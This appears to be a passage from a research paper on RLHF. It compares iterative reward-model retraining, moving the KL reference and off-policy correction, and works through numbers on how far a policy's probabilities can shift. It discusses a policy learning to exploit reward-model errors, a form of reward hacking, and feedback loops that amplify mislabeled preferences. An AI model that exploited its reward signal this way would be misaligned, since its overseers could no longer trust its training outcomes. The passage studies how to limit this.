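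Another possible explanation is that a newly trained reward model makes different mistakes, so the errors the policy had learned to exploit no longer raise its reward. Retraining on the same pairs with equal weights would test this, but the main ablations do not include that run.

Moving the KL reference also weakens the protection against rare, overrated responses. If each stage reached its exact optimum with an unchanged reward, m stages would have the same effect as dividing τ by m. With a reward gap of 3 and τ = 1, the policy would give the better response 95.3% of the time after one stage and 99.99% after three. If rewards have a range of 3, training could multiply a response's probability by at most about 20 after one stage and about 8,100 after three. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also improved the results, but less than their method did.

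Off-policy correction addresses a different problem from FPO. Even with perfect weights, it would only match the result of refitting the reward model on the current policy's responses, and in the first case of the three-answer example, the policy still gives the long answer after that refit. Neither method can correct wrong labels. Li and colleagues warn that the feedback loop can amplify such errors, because the policy produces more of the responses that were wrongly preferred.
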